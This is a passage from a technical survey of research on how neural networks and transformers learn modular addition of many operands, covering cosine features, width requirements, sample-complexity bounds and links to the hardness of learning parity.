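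Their theorem assumes that some frequencies are stronger than others in the encoding of the numbers, and these differences determine the order in which the frequencies are learned. In a one-hot encoding, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theorem doesn't predict which comes first. It also assumes that neurons keep their frequency once they start to grow. Marchetti and colleagues observed this approximately in training, and more clearly with smaller initial weights.

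## Training a network on many operands and checking what it learned

Gradient descent finds cosine weights for three, four and five operands, at least in wide networks trained on half of all possible inputs. Marchetti and colleagues explain how this can happen when training starts from very small weights. They predict that the network learns one frequency after another.

### Learning one frequency at a time

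In this account, every neuron starts dormant, with weights close to zero, and slowly turns toward the direction that best matches the remaining error. As in the margin proof, only the neuron's product term matters, and the best direction is a set of k+1 cosines with the same frequency.

Neurons that have turned this way grow quickly, and the loss drops sharply. The remaining error no longer contains their frequency, so the neurons still dormant turn towards another one. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with a plateau before each drop. Kunin and colleagues introduced this two-stage description, called alternating gradient flows, in 2025 and applied it to two operands. Marchetti and colleagues extend it to any k.

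In a conference summary, Marchetti and colleagues call these stages phases of "grokking". The theory assumes training on all inputs, however, so there is no test set, and it is the training loss that drops late.

The order of the frequencies depends on how the numbers enter the network. The theory covers any encoding that starts from a fixed list of p values, averaging zero, and represents the number a by shifting the list a places. Centred one-hot vectors are one example. If X(ζ) is the strength of frequency ζ in this list, the network next learns whichever remaining frequency has the highest value of

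X(ζ)^(k+1) / C^((k−1)/2)

C is 1 for the frequency p/2, which exists only for even p, and 2 for all others. For odd p, C therefore makes no difference, and the network always learns the strongest remaining frequency next. For even p, the frequency p/2 has an advantage that grows with k. With one-hot inputs, a network trained with even p should therefore first learn whether the answer is odd or even (own calculation).

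For p = 7 and an encoding whose three frequencies have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the network learns the frequencies in that order, and the steps remove 64%, 29% and 7% of the loss for any number of operands k. But the first frequency's value in the rule is 3.4 times the second's for two operands and 11.4 times for five, so more operands should spread the steps further apart in time (own calculation). Marchetti and colleagues saw a similar effect in a related task, combining k rotations and reflections of a triangle. The delay between learning the first and second features grew as k rose from 2 to 5, although they also changed the size of the starting weights between runs.

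### How a neuron chooses when all frequencies are equally strong

With one-hot inputs and odd p, the rule produces a tie. For two operands, Wang and colleagues propose that each neuron's random starting weights break the tie. While the weights are small, a neuron's amplitudes at one frequency reinforce each other and hardly interact with those at other frequencies. The frequency with the most favourable start is the first to grow rapidly, and it comes to dominate the neuron. As it grows, the output phase approaches the sum of the input phases. Weight decay shrinks a neuron towards zero if none of its frequencies begins to grow rapidly in time.

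One experiment compared a trained network with a simplified model that contained only the leading terms and started from the same weights. The network worked modulo 7 and had 50 neurons with the GELU activation, a smoothed version of ReLU. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified model arrived at the same frequency for 93% of those. Guessing among three frequencies would match about 33% of the time.

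The same reasoning suggests that take-off time depends more strongly on amplitude as operands are added (own calculation). If all k+1 amplitudes at a frequency have the same size A, they grow at a rate proportional to Aᵏ, and the time until take-off is proportional to 1/A^(k−1). A frequency whose amplitudes are 20% larger than another's takes off 17% sooner with two operands and 52% sooner with five, so neurons should settle more clearly on one frequency when there are more operands. Halving the weights doubles the wait with two operands and multiplies it by 16 with five. Marchetti and colleagues remove this slowdown from their theory by giving neurons with smaller weights a higher learning rate, which ordinary gradient descent does not do.

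### What the theory proves and what it assumes

Marchetti and colleagues prove which direction is best for a dormant neuron. They then assume that enough neurons start growing together and that all of them keep the chosen frequency. Under these assumptions, they prove how far the group can reduce the loss and which function it then computes.

A partial result supports the first assumption. The part of the loss that comes from the product terms never pushes a neuron towards a different frequency. Only the cross-terms can do that, and they disappear once the neurons have learned to cancel them. But the proof is incomplete because nothing guarantees this cancellation while the neurons are still growing, which is when it matters most.

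The theory also needs an activation whose series expansion around zero contains a k-th power term. The expansion of tanh, an S-shaped activation, has a cubic term but no quadratic one, and the reverse is true of GELU. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks with both activations and found that tanh with three operands and GELU with two produced learning curves like those of power activations. When the pairings were swapped, the networks seemed to learn several frequencies at once. Wang and colleagues likewise found that two-operand networks generalised poorly with tanh but well with squaring.

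### 2,205 runs at different widths

To see how wide a network must be in practice, Marchetti and colleagues trained 2,205 networks with one hidden layer. They used 21 widths from 18 to 378 neurons, every modulus from 2 to 22, and two to six operands. Each training step used 1,000 new random inputs. A run ended when the loss had fallen by 99.9% or after a million steps.

They report that the results match the width of their exact construction, (k+1) · 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons per frequency. But the grid tests this much better for few operands than for many (own calculation):

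| Operands | Predicted width for p = 22 | Runs at or above the predicted width, out of 441 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 414 |
| 3 | 176 | 346 |
| 4 | 440 | 188 |
| 5 | 1,056 | 66 |
| 6 | 2,464 | 18 |

With six operands, only the networks for moduli 2 and 3 were wide enough. The failures at larger moduli fit the formula's width threshold, but they would also fit a considerably higher one.

The case p = 2 shows that the predicted width is not a lower bound, although the caption of their figure calls it one. Here the only frequency turns bits into signs, and a single product unit of 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons multiplies these signs exactly. Adding six bits modulo 2 therefore takes at most 32 neurons, while the formula gives 224 (own calculation).

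The same caption describes all the networks as having quadratic activations, which cannot be right for three or more operands if any of those runs succeeded. A sum of squares combines at most two operands at a time, and two operands give no information about the sum of three or more, so such a network could not reduce the loss at all (own calculation). The appendix does not name the activation used in the runs, but it calculates the predicted width for k-th powers and scales the starting weights so that a product of k+1 of them has the same size for every k. Both suggest that the activation was the k-th power.

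Marchetti and colleagues found networks somewhat narrower than the predicted width that performed well without being exact, often after unstable training. They call these partial solutions and attribute them to having too few neurons to cancel all the cross-terms. A network could also save neurons by leaving out a frequency. For four operands modulo 21, the formula gives 400 neurons for all ten frequencies, but 360 are enough for nine. A network with those nine would keep 10% of the loss and count as a failure, yet it would answer every input correctly with a margin of at least 94% of its top score (own calculation).

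These runs test width, not the staircase theory, because they used one-hot inputs, for which the theory doesn't predict an order when p is odd, and the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for every weight. They also don't measure generalisation, because each step draws fresh random inputs, so there is no fixed test set. A full-length run draws a billion inputs, about nine times the number of possible inputs for six operands modulo 22.

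### Looking for cosines in trained networks

Two other groups trained networks with k-th power activations on half of all inputs. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports a network with 5,000 neurons that learned to add four numbers modulo 11. Li and colleagues trained networks for three operands modulo 97 with 1,536 neurons, four modulo 47 with 2,944, and five modulo 23 with 5,632. These widths equal those of the networks in their margin proof.

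The most direct check is the Fourier spectrum of a neuron's weights, which shows what share of their total power is at each frequency. Li and colleagues found that after training, the largest share was close to 100% for almost all neurons, so each of these had settled on a single frequency. They found the same for three and five operands. For random starting weights modulo 47, the largest share is about 16% on average (own calculation).

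The inverse participation ratio condenses the whole spectrum into one number by squaring the shares and adding them up. It is 1 if one frequency has all the power, and it falls as the power spreads out. With p = 11, which has five frequencies, some examples are:

| Shares of the five frequencies | Inverse participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 100%, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 80%, 20%, 0, 0, 0 | 0.68 |
| 50%, 50%, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
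| 20% each | 0.2 |

These values count ζ and p−ζ as one frequency. A standard Fourier transform lists them separately, so a pure cosine would have a ratio of 1/2, whereas *Grokking Modular Polynomials* states a ratio of 1 for its formula. Random weights have a ratio of about 0.33 modulo 11 and 0.08 modulo 47 (own calculation), so when p is small, a moderately high ratio is weaker evidence that the network has learned the formula.

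*Grokking Modular Polynomials* averages the ratio over each neuron's five weight vectors, one for each operand and one for the output, and then over all neurons. In the four-operand network, this average rose steadily throughout training, while test accuracy improved only long after training accuracy. Nanda and colleagues similarly saw the cosine mechanism build up in their transformer before test accuracy jumped. By the end of training, the neurons in the four-operand network had periodic weights like those in the formula.

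A neuron can have a ratio of 1 and still contribute nothing to the useful wave. This happens if its weight vectors are pure cosines of different frequencies, or if the frequencies match but the output phase is a quarter turn away from the sum of the input phases (own calculation).

The phases therefore need checking too. Wang and colleagues checked them in two-operand networks with 2,000 neurons and p = 113. During training, neurons with a clear dominant frequency came to have that frequency in both inputs and the output, and their output phases approached the sum of their input phases. The same alignment appears in work by He and colleagues, who describe the trained network as taking a majority vote among its neurons.

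The evidence is weaker for three or more operands. Li and colleagues prove the phase condition for maximum-margin networks but don't measure it in the networks they trained, and the inverse participation ratio does not depend on phases. A simple test would be to average the cosine of the phase error over all neurons. The result would be 1 if every neuron met the condition and about 0 if the phases were unrelated.

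Li and colleagues also counted how many neurons used each frequency. In the network for four operands, each of the 23 frequencies was used by nearly the same number of neurons. They see this as support for their theorem that a maximum-margin network uses every frequency. This is weak evidence because chance would produce the same pattern. If frequencies were assigned at random to the 2,944 neurons, each frequency would get about 128 neurons, and the probability that any frequency would be missing is practically zero (own calculation). Networks with barely enough neurons for a few frequencies would be a better test.

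The last check is accuracy on unseen inputs, which is easier to pass with many operands than it seems. Four different numbers can appear in 24 orders, so if half of all ordered lists are in the training set, almost every test list is a reordering of a training list. For four operands modulo 47, only about 0.03% of test lists are not (own calculation). A network that had memorised the answers and learned to ignore order would score almost 100%. High test accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a network can add, which makes the evidence from the weights more important. A stricter test would keep all orders of the same numbers together in either the training set or the test set.

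### Cosines in one-layer transformers

Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads for three operands modulo 61, four modulo 31 and five modulo 17. An attention head uses two sets of weights, called keys and queries, to set how strongly each position of the input draws on every other position. These weights combine into a single matrix. In the trained heads that Li and colleagues show, this matrix had the form of a two-dimensional cosine, with waves along both rows and columns.

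They conclude that attention layers learn similarly to networks with one hidden layer. They also take the success with five operands as evidence against earlier suggestions that ordinary attention, which compares positions in pairs, has difficulty with sums of three numbers.

The waves suggest that the heads represent numbers on circles. But the waves appear in the part of the network that determines where each head attends, and Li and colleagues don't trace how the transformer gets from there to the sum. The margin theorem doesn't cover this step either.

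### Why grokking weakened with more operands

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on two to five operands, again with 160 heads and half of all inputs as training data. All of them grokked, but the delay between fitting the training data and generalising became less pronounced as the number of operands increased.

Li and colleagues base their explanation on the idea that grokking is a switch between two kinds of learning. At first, a network can fit its training data by recombining the random features it started with, which hardly changes its weights and doesn't generalise. Later it learns features that suit the task. They argue that sums of more operands are too complicated for the first approach, so the network has to learn useful features to fit the training data at all. Training then takes longer, but test accuracy follows training accuracy more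 closely. They measure the task's complexity by the width in their theorem.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the modulus fell from 97 to 5 as the number of operands rose. The aim was to keep the datasets at roughly the same size, although the largest is still almost ten times the smallest. The smaller moduli changed several other things too (own calculation):

| Operands | p | Possible inputs | Accuracy from guessing | Width in the theorem | Width of the phase average | Test inputs that are new in every order |
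|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 9,409 | 1% | 384 | 288 | 51% |
| 3 | 31 | 29,791 | 3% | 480 | 240 | 5% |
| 4 | 11 | 14,641 | 9% | 640 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 20% | 1,024 | 192 | 0.4% |

The theorem's width rises with k, as the explanation requires. But the smaller phase-average network reaches the same margin, and its width falls from 288 to 192, so by this measure the tasks became slightly easier.

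The last column suggests a simpler explanation for the shorter delay. With two operands, half of the test inputs do not appear in the training data in any order, so memorising that data is little help. With five operands, 99.6% of test inputs are reorderings of training inputs. A transformer receives information about order only through position signals added to its inputs, so it may learn early to ignore order. Fitting the training data would then also give it nearly all the test answers, and the delay would shrink even if it never learned to add.

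The network in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* grokked clearly on the same task as the third transformer in the table, four operands modulo 11 with half of the inputs, so four operands don't rule out clear grokking. However, its weight decay setting was 5, compared with 0.001 for the transformers, and its separate embeddings didn't force it to treat reordered inputs alike. An experiment to isolate the effect of k would have to keep the modulus and the network fixed and hold out all orders of the test numbers.

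## How many training examples are needed

Most of the trained networks described so far learned from half of all possible inputs. This is impossible for long sums, since 16 operands modulo 257 have about 3.6 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Networks can learn from far fewer examples, but the number depends on how they learn, how wide they are and which activation they use.

### Learning without new features

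A network that only recombines its random starting features, as many do early in training, behaves like a kernel method. A kernel method uses a fixed measure of similarity to compare a new input with every training example, and outputs a weighted sum of these similarities.

For two operands, *Why Do You Grok?* proves that kernel methods of this kind need a constant fraction of all p² pairs. One-hot encoding makes the numbers unrelated symbols, so the method performs equally well on every table produced by renaming the operands and answers. With n examples, it has only n coefficients to adjust, which is too few to fit all these tables. The result extends to k operands, where the number of examples needed grows like pᵏ. However, the result concerns squared error, and it is still unknown whether the same limit holds for accuracy, since a network with a large squared error can still give the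 correct answer the highest score.

A network that learns new features can succeed with fewer examples. The same work proves that order p^(5/3) examples are enough for two operands, up to logarithmic factors, if the network's margin is close to the largest possible for the size of its largest weight. For p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,600, out of 12,769 possible pairs (own calculation). In the experiments, the similarity measure hardly changed until the networks had fitted their training data, then changed sharply.

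### Counting the answers a network can give

Huang and Li prove a bound that holds for any training method and covers networks with a shared embedding and most common activations, including ReLU, sine and powers. A network's errors on its training data and on new inputs differ by at most about √(Np/n), up to logarithmic factors. A network that fits its training data therefore generalises well once n is much larger than N·p.

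The proof uses the Natarajan dimension of a class of networks, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can shatter. The class shatters a set if we can pick two different answers for each input so that, however we then choose one of the two for each input, some network in the class gives all the chosen answers. On such a set, knowing the answers to some inputs does not help predict the answers to the others.

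Huang and Li limit this dimension by counting:

1. To shatter n inputs, the networks must be able to produce at least 2ⁿ different lists of answers.
2. A list of answers depends only on which score is higher in each pair of scores. With p scores per input, that makes n·p(p−1)/2 comparisons.
3. With k-th powers, the difference between two scores is a polynomial of degree k+1 in the network's 2Np weights. For sine, the addition formulas give a polynomial of the same degree in the output weights and in the sines and cosines of the input weights.
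4. By a classical result, M polynomials of degree r in D variables can have at most 2·(2eMr/D)^D different combinations of signs, where e is 2.718.

For fixed D, the limit in step 4 grows only as a power of n, while 2ⁿ grows exponentially. The number of inputs the networks can shatter is therefore at most about D times a logarithmic factor, where D is proportional to N·p.

For sine, the argument works only because the first layer receives whole-number counts that add up to k. Without a limit on the inputs, a single sine neuron with one weight w can shatter sets of any size. On the inputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the sign of sin(2πwx) follows the binary digits of w, so we can choose w to produce any pattern of signs.

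The two sine neurons that can add any number of operands need order p examples, because k affects the bound only through logarithms. For power activations, the width of the exact network grows exponentially with k, and the bound grows with it. That network also needs separate embeddings. For these, Huang and Li's more general bound replaces N·p with the total number of weights, which is (k+1)·N·p. For p = 47, the values are (own calculation):

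| Operands | Possible inputs | N·p, two sine neurons | N·p, exact power network | Weights of the exact power network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,209 | 94 | 6,486 | 19,458 |
| 3 | 103,823 | 94 | 17,296 | 69,184 |
| 4 | 4,879,681 | 94 | 43,240 | 216,200 |
| 5 | 229 million | 94 | 103,776 | 622,656 |
| 6 | 10.8 billion | 94 | 242,144 | 1,695,008 |

For two operands, the power network's N·p and number of weights both exceed the number of possible inputs, so the bound is useless. For four operands, N·p is 0.9% of all inputs and the number of weights is 4.4%. Each further operand multiplies N·p by less than 2.5 but the number of inputs by 47, so the share of inputs needed for training keeps falling even though the number of examples grows exponentially.

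These figures show how the requirement scales and are not forecasts. With the constants from the proof, the Natarajan dimension of two sine neurons for four operands modulo 47 is at most about 5,400, or 57 times N·p. The general theorem that converts this dimension into an error bound includes another, unknown constant. Even if it were 1, guaranteeing an error below 10% would take about two million examples, nine times the number of distinct inputs that a shared embedding can receive (own calculation). The bound also assumes that training finds a network that fits the data, which may be difficult with only two neurons.

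### Why about p examples are necessary

A learner that already knows the rule needs no examples, so a lower limit on the number of examples has to assume something about the learner. Huang and Li assume that it treats all answers alike, meaning that swapping the names of two answers in the training data swaps them in its predictions and changes nothing else. Gradient descent and Adam have this property when the output weights start out random and independent.

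Such a learner cannot tell apart the answers that never occur in its training data. If K answers are missing and one of them is correct, it can do no better than guess among the K. All p sums are equally likely for random operands, so its average error is at least (K−1)/p.

The expected number of missing answers is p·(1−1/p)ⁿ. For p = 47, 94 examples leave about six answers unseen, which makes the average error at least 11%. With 141 examples, about two are missing and the limit is 2.7% (own calculation). Huang and Li prove that, for large p, reliably getting the error down to ε takes at least

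n ≥ (p−1) · (ln(1/ε) − 1)

examples. Two sine neurons therefore come within logarithmic factors of the best possible result for this kind of learner. The argument does not depend on k, and it leaves a large gap for power activations, where the upper bound is exponential in k.

### Bounds for wide networks

A bound that grows with N is not useful when a network has far more weights than training examples, so Huang and Li also prove bounds that depend on the margin instead of the width. For sine networks with at least 2p neurons, they divide the smallest margin on the training data by the largest sum of absolute output weights for any one answer. If this ratio is at least some constant, the error on new inputs is at most about p/√n, so order p² examples are enough at any such width.

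Some sine networks have such a margin. One has two neurons for each of p frequencies and gives the correct answer a score of p and every other answer a score of 0. Its output weights add up to at most 1.41p per answer, so the ratio is at least 0.71 (own calculation). A network with only two neurons and a single frequency has a ratio of about 0.006 for p = 47, which is too small for this theorem, but the counting bound still applies.

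For ReLU networks, the corresponding bound on the error is about

p · k^(1.5k+2.5) · 6.34ᵏ · √(k/n)

For four operands, this bound is more than 400 million times the one for sine, so it guarantees nothing at any realistic n (own calculation). Huang and Li again attribute the exponential factor to their construction. The ReLU networks they trained had much larger margins at much smaller widths.

The sawtooth network described earlier also suggests that the factor is avoidable. Going from four to eight operands modulo 47 shrinks its margin relative to the same measure of weight size by a factor of 2.3, while the margin that Huang and Li guarantee for their construction shrinks by a factor of about 150 billion (own calculation).

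*TESLA* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a learnable combination of sines and cosines, rather than a pure sine, as the periodic activation for parity. It also obtains complexity bounds by constraining the combination's coefficients.

### Sine against ReLU in training

Huang and Li compared the two activations on adding two numbers modulo 307 (94,249 ordered inputs), three modulo 97 (912,673) and four modulo 53 (about 7.9 million). For each task they varied the width and the number of training examples, used the same settings for both activations and trained for up to 300,000 passes through the data.

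With the same width and training data, the sine networks were consistently more accurate on new inputs. Their advantage grew as the networks became narrower, until the networks were too narrow to train well. For a fixed number of examples, narrower networks also had higher test accuracy with both activations, as long as they could still fit the data. This agrees with a bound that grows with N.

The sine networks' advantage depends partly on the optimiser. These runs used AdamW with weight decay set to zero. When Huang and Li switched to plain stochastic gradient descent for three operands, the ReLU networks did about as well as before. The sine networks still did better than ReLU, but they improved much more slowly after fitting their training data and never reached the accuracy they had with AdamW.

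In further runs with wide networks, moderate weight decay increased both the normalised margin and test accuracy. Too much weight decay prevented the networks from fitting the training data, and test accuracy fell.

They also trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add three numbers modulo 97. The training sets ranged from 4,000 to 24,000 examples, or 0.4% to 2.6% of all ordered lists. The transformer needed substantially fewer examples to reach high test accuracy with sine as the activation function in its feed-forward block than with ReLU or GELU.

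Test lists that reorder a training list can't explain this success. Even with 24,000 training examples, only about 15% of random test lists contain the same numbers as some training list (own calculation), so a transformer that memorised its data and ignored order would fail on most of the test.

### Longer lists than in training

A network that has learned the rule should also add longer lists of numbers than it saw in training. Huang and Li trained networks of 1,024 neurons on a mixture of lists with 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 numbers, then tested them on lists with up to 811.

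Once the training set reached 8,000 examples, about 1,100 for each length, the sine networks were perfect at the training lengths and almost perfect on much longer lists. The ReLU networks did poorly even at the training lengths and quickly fell to chance on longer lists. The comparison shows the best of seven weight-decay settings for each length, so results at different lengths may come from different networks. Adding a bias to the sine networks made them accurate over a wider range of lengths and weight-decay settings.

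Huang and Li connect the failure of ReLU to their theorem about networks without a bias that add different numbers of operands. But that theorem rules out only perfect accuracy, and the inputs it relies on, such as lists of three ones and four ones, are rare among random lists.

It probably matters more that, without a bias, a ReLU network's answer depends only on the proportions in which the numbers occur. Replacing one number in a list of 811 changes two of these proportions by only 1/811 each, yet it can change the sum to any other value. As lists get longer, the network would have to react to smaller differences, which training on short lists doesn't teach it to do. The ReLU networks in this comparison had no bias, so the comparison doesn't show how much a bias would have helped.

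### Sums of up to 128 numbers

Research on encryption has produced the longest sums. Several new encryption standards rely on a problem called learning with errors, and neural networks that attack this problem must add many numbers modulo p. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer transformers to add 16 to 128 numbers modulo 257, 3,329, 42,899 and 974,269. The best earlier results they list go up to six numbers and a modulus of 1,000.

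Their networks receive each number as its point on the circle at frequency 1, so they do not have to learn this representation. They output a point, which is then converted back into a number.

The networks learned nothing from uniformly random lists, so Saxena and colleagues included many training lists in which most operands are zero. This change was decisive. In the version that worked best, as later researchers describe it, the probability that a list has z randomly filled positions is proportional to 1/√(k−z+1), where k is the number of operands. Full lists are still the most common, but with 16 operands, 16% of the lists have at most four filled positions (own calculation). Such lists practically never occur in uniform data modulo 257.

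The networks learned to add lists with few non-zero numbers first and fuller lists later. A curriculum, which trains on easy lists first and then on all of them, also worked but was less reliable. The table shows the share of answers within 0.5% of p from the correct sum, tested on uniformly random lists. For the mixture and the curriculum, it gives the range over the four moduli, each averaged over eight runs:

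| Operands | Mixture with sparse lists | Curriculum | Uniform lists, p = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6–99.7% | 99.4–99.7% | 1.2% |
| 32 | 99.2–99.4% | 97.8–98.8% | 1.3% |
| 64 | 97.3–98.5% | 91.2–95.7% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 92.1–95.8% | 77.3–85.1% | 1.3% |

For p = 257, this measure accepts an answer that is off by 1, so random guessing scores 1.2%. For p = 974,269, it accepts an error of up to 4,871 (own calculation). The results for large moduli therefore show only that the networks find the approximate position on the circle, not that they add exactly. For 16 operands modulo 257, however, networks trained in the same way computed functions such as the squared sum plus the first operand exactly about 95% of the time.

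Most runs used 10 million different examples, ten times each. For p = 257, Saxena and colleagues also varied the number of different examples while keeping the total, including repeats, at 100 million. For 128 operands, accuracy was 96.1% when each example was used ten times, 91.5% when each was used once, and 86.1% when 100,000 examples were used 1,000 times each. For 16 operands, training on 100,000 different examples still gave 99.3%.

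They also added a penalty to the loss for outputs near the centre of the circle, because a network that has learned nothing can minimise its squared error by always outputting the centre. With up to 32 operands, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Varying the training data also helped with parity. Transformers trained only on 256-bit strings did no better than chance, while those trained on strings of mixed lengths reached 99.4% accuracy.

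### Changing the labels instead of the inputs

Training on sparse lists makes the training inputs differ from the test inputs. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) keep the inputs uniform and change some labels instead. For 10% to 40% of training examples, the label is the sum modulo Kp, where K is a whole number from 4 to 9. At test time, the network only has to give the sum modulo p.

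For 64 operands modulo 974,269, the new method put 97.0% of answers within 0.05p of the correct sum after training on 100,000 examples. The sparse method reached 9.5% with the same number of examples, which is no better than guessing, and 93.9% with a million. In tests with eight operands modulo 97, the sparse method also often failed after small changes to the architecture or the starting weights, while the new method was robust to them.

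Sparse lists may need longer training rather than ten times as much data, and the comparison does not show which. Kikuchi and colleagues passed through the data only ten times, so a network with 100,000 different examples trained on a million in total, counting repeats. Saxena and colleagues trained their networks on 100 million in total, and with 100,000 different sparse examples, the networks put 95.7% of answers for 64 operands modulo 257 within 0.5% of p.

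Kikuchi and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument against sparse training. It gives a lower bound on the gap between training and test error, but it assumes that the network makes errors on lists without zeros, which make up most of the test data. The same bound would hold for any training distribution, so the argument doesn't show that sparse lists cause these errors.

Both groups link a list's difficulty to how often its sum passes the modulus. The sums of sparse lists pass it about a third less often on average, and sums also pass the larger modulus less often. But Saxena and colleagues got equally good results when they filled the empty positions with a fixed random number instead of zero. For p = 3,329 that number was 3,176, which makes the sums pass the modulus more often than in uniform data.

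Another explanation fits all these results. In uniform data, knowing any k−1 operands gives no information about the sum, because the last operand can still move it to any value. Learning only part of the task therefore does not improve the network's predictions. In a list with three filled positions, those three operands and the number of fixed operands determine the answer. The larger modulus has a similar effect. The sum of 64 operands averages about 32p, with a standard deviation of 2.3p, so modulo 9p the answers cluster on one part of the circle and each operand shifts them only slightly (own calculation). Both methods let the network learn something before it can combine all k operands.

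The circular output also affects how many examples are needed. A training set of 100,000 examples contains at most about 10% of the 974,269 possible answers. A learner that treated the answers as unrelated symbols would have to guess whenever the correct answer was not in the training set. On a circle, an unseen answer lies between answers the network has seen, so Huang and Li's lower limit of order p does not apply.

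## Why sums of many operands resemble parity, and how hard parity is to learn

Parity and longer sums share the same main obstacle, which is that knowing any k−1 of the k random operands gives no information about the answer. Li and colleagues connect their exponential network width to the known hardness of learning parity. Whether this connection holds depends on what the learner has to find.

### Cosines that become signs

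For p = 2, the only non-zero frequency is 1, and a cosine weight is cos(πa + φ). This equals cos φ for a = 0 and −cos φ for a = 1. The phase only rescales the weight, which is always a multiple of the sign x = (−1)ᵃ. The useful wave becomes a product of signs:

cos(π(a₁ + … + aₖ − c)) = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₖ · (−1)ᶜ

The bits 1, 0 and 1, for example, become −1, +1 and −1. Their product is +1, so the sum is even.

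Modulo 2, adding and subtracting an operand are the same, so every wave from the product term is useful, and a single product unit, with 512 neurons for ten bits, is enough. Much smaller networks are possible because parity depends only on how many of the bits are 1:

| Network for ten bits | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Tenth powers that multiply any ten numbers | 512 |
| ReLU neurons that count the ones | 11 |
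| Tenth powers that count the ones | 10 |
| Cosine | 1 |

The ReLU network is the integer-sum construction for p = 2. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, state that k+1 ReLU neurons with modest weights can compute the parity of k bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give k as the minimum number of neurons for both ReLU and k-th powers with biases. They also note that a single sinusoidal neuron can represent any parity. If S is the number of ones, the neuron's weighted sum is πS and its output is cos(πS), which is +1 for even S and −1 for odd S.

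The power neurons don't even need biases (own calculation). Since x₁² = 1, for even k

(t·x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ)ᵏ = (t + x₁x₂ + … + x₁xₖ)ᵏ

so the first operand does the work of a bias. The k−1 products on the right are themselves signs, and multiplying them together gives the parity of all k bits. Their sum can take only k different values, so k neurons with suitable values of t can produce any function of it. For odd k, an extra factor of x₁ appears on both sides of the problem and the method still works.

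A network for parity can therefore be tiny. The difficulty lies in finding it.

### What the learner has to find

Discussions of parity often run together three problems of very different difficulty:

- Adding all the operands. There is only one rule, and anyone who knows it needs no data. For p = 2, this is the full parity. It is the task that the networks in the previous sections learned.
- Finding a hidden rule. In the sparse parity problem, the input has d bits and the label is the parity of k of them, but the learner doesn't know which k. For general p, each of the k operands has a hidden coefficient, and the label is s₁a₁ + … + sₖaₖ modulo p. There are pᵏ such rules.
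- Finding a hidden rule from unreliable labels. In learning parity with noise, every label is wrong with some fixed probability. In learning with errors, the problem behind the new encryption standards, a small random number distorts every label modulo p.

In principle, learning a hidden parity rule doesn't take much data. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 bits out of 100, and each label can at best halve the number of candidates, so at least 44 examples are necessary (own calculation). For k hidden bits out of d, Barak and colleagues put the requirement at about k · log d examples. These counts don't include the computation needed to find the hidden bits from the examples.

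### Why averages reveal almost nothing

The classical argument for the hardness of parity concerns statistical query (SQ) learners, which see only approximate averages over the data. It has five steps:

1. Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Multiplying x₁x₂ by x₁x₃ gives x₂x₃, which is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. A guess that includes nine of the ten relevant bits therefore agrees with the labels no more often than a coin toss.
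2. The learner chooses a function of the input x and the label y, with values between −1 and 1. It receives the average of this function over all inputs, with an error of up to τ.
3. Since y is either +1 or −1, the function can always take the form g(x) + y · h(x). The average of g is the same for every hidden rule, so only the correlation between h and the target parity carries information.
4. The squares of h's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, as in Pythagoras's theorem. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ.
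5. For all the other parities, the average of g alone is an acceptable answer. A query that receives this answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

With 10 relevant bits out of 100 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million candidates, so the learner needs at least 17 million queries (own calculation). Barak and colleagues write that, in general, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least of order dᵏ. If any subset of the bits can be the hidden one, there are 2ᵈ candidates, and an SQ learner needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises this result, which Blum and colleagues proved in 1994.

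The argument applies to neural networks because each entry of a gradient is an average of some function of input and label. This makes gradient descent with limited precision an SQ learner, whatever the network's architecture. An average over n random examples has an error of about 1/√n, so a tolerance of τ = 0.001 corresponds to batches of a million examples.

Gradient descent can escape this limit if its gradients are very precise or its batches are very small. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity if the architecture and starting weights make the network simulate an ordinary computer program. Such a network is impractical, but it shows that the SQ bound does not apply to all gradient training.

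### Hidden coefficients modulo p

For prime p, the same argument covers all pᵏ rules with hidden coefficients (own calculation). If the coefficients of one rule are not a multiple of another's, as with a₁ + 2a₂ and a₁ + 3a₂, the two labels are independent, and each of the p² possible pairs of labels occurs equally often. But the label of 2a₁ + 4a₂ is always twice that of a₁ + 2a₂, so a single query can detect a rule and its multiples together.

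For a given query, we can compare the answer under each rule with the answer for completely random labels. A Fourier expansion of the query shows that the squared differences between the two answers sum to at most p−1 over all the rules. Each query therefore rules out at most (p−1)/τ² rules, which for p = 2 is again 1/τ².

For four operands modulo 47 and τ = 0.01, this bound shows only that the learner needs at least 11 queries. For 16 operands modulo 257, the learner needs at least 10³⁰, even with τ = 0.001. Most of the training experiments used small cases, where the bound is no obstacle, but long sums would require too many queries to be practical.

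### Solving equations instead

A learner that sees individual examples can find a noiseless rule easily, because every example is a linear equation for the hidden coefficients. Suppose there are two operands modulo 5. If the operands 1 and 1 have the label 0, and the operands 1 and 2 have the label 2, then

s₁ + s₂ = 0 and s₁ + 2s₂ = 2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives s₂ = 2, so s₁ = 3. Gaussian elimination does this systematically for k unknowns, in about k³ steps. It works modulo any prime p, because division by any nonzero number is possible modulo a prime.

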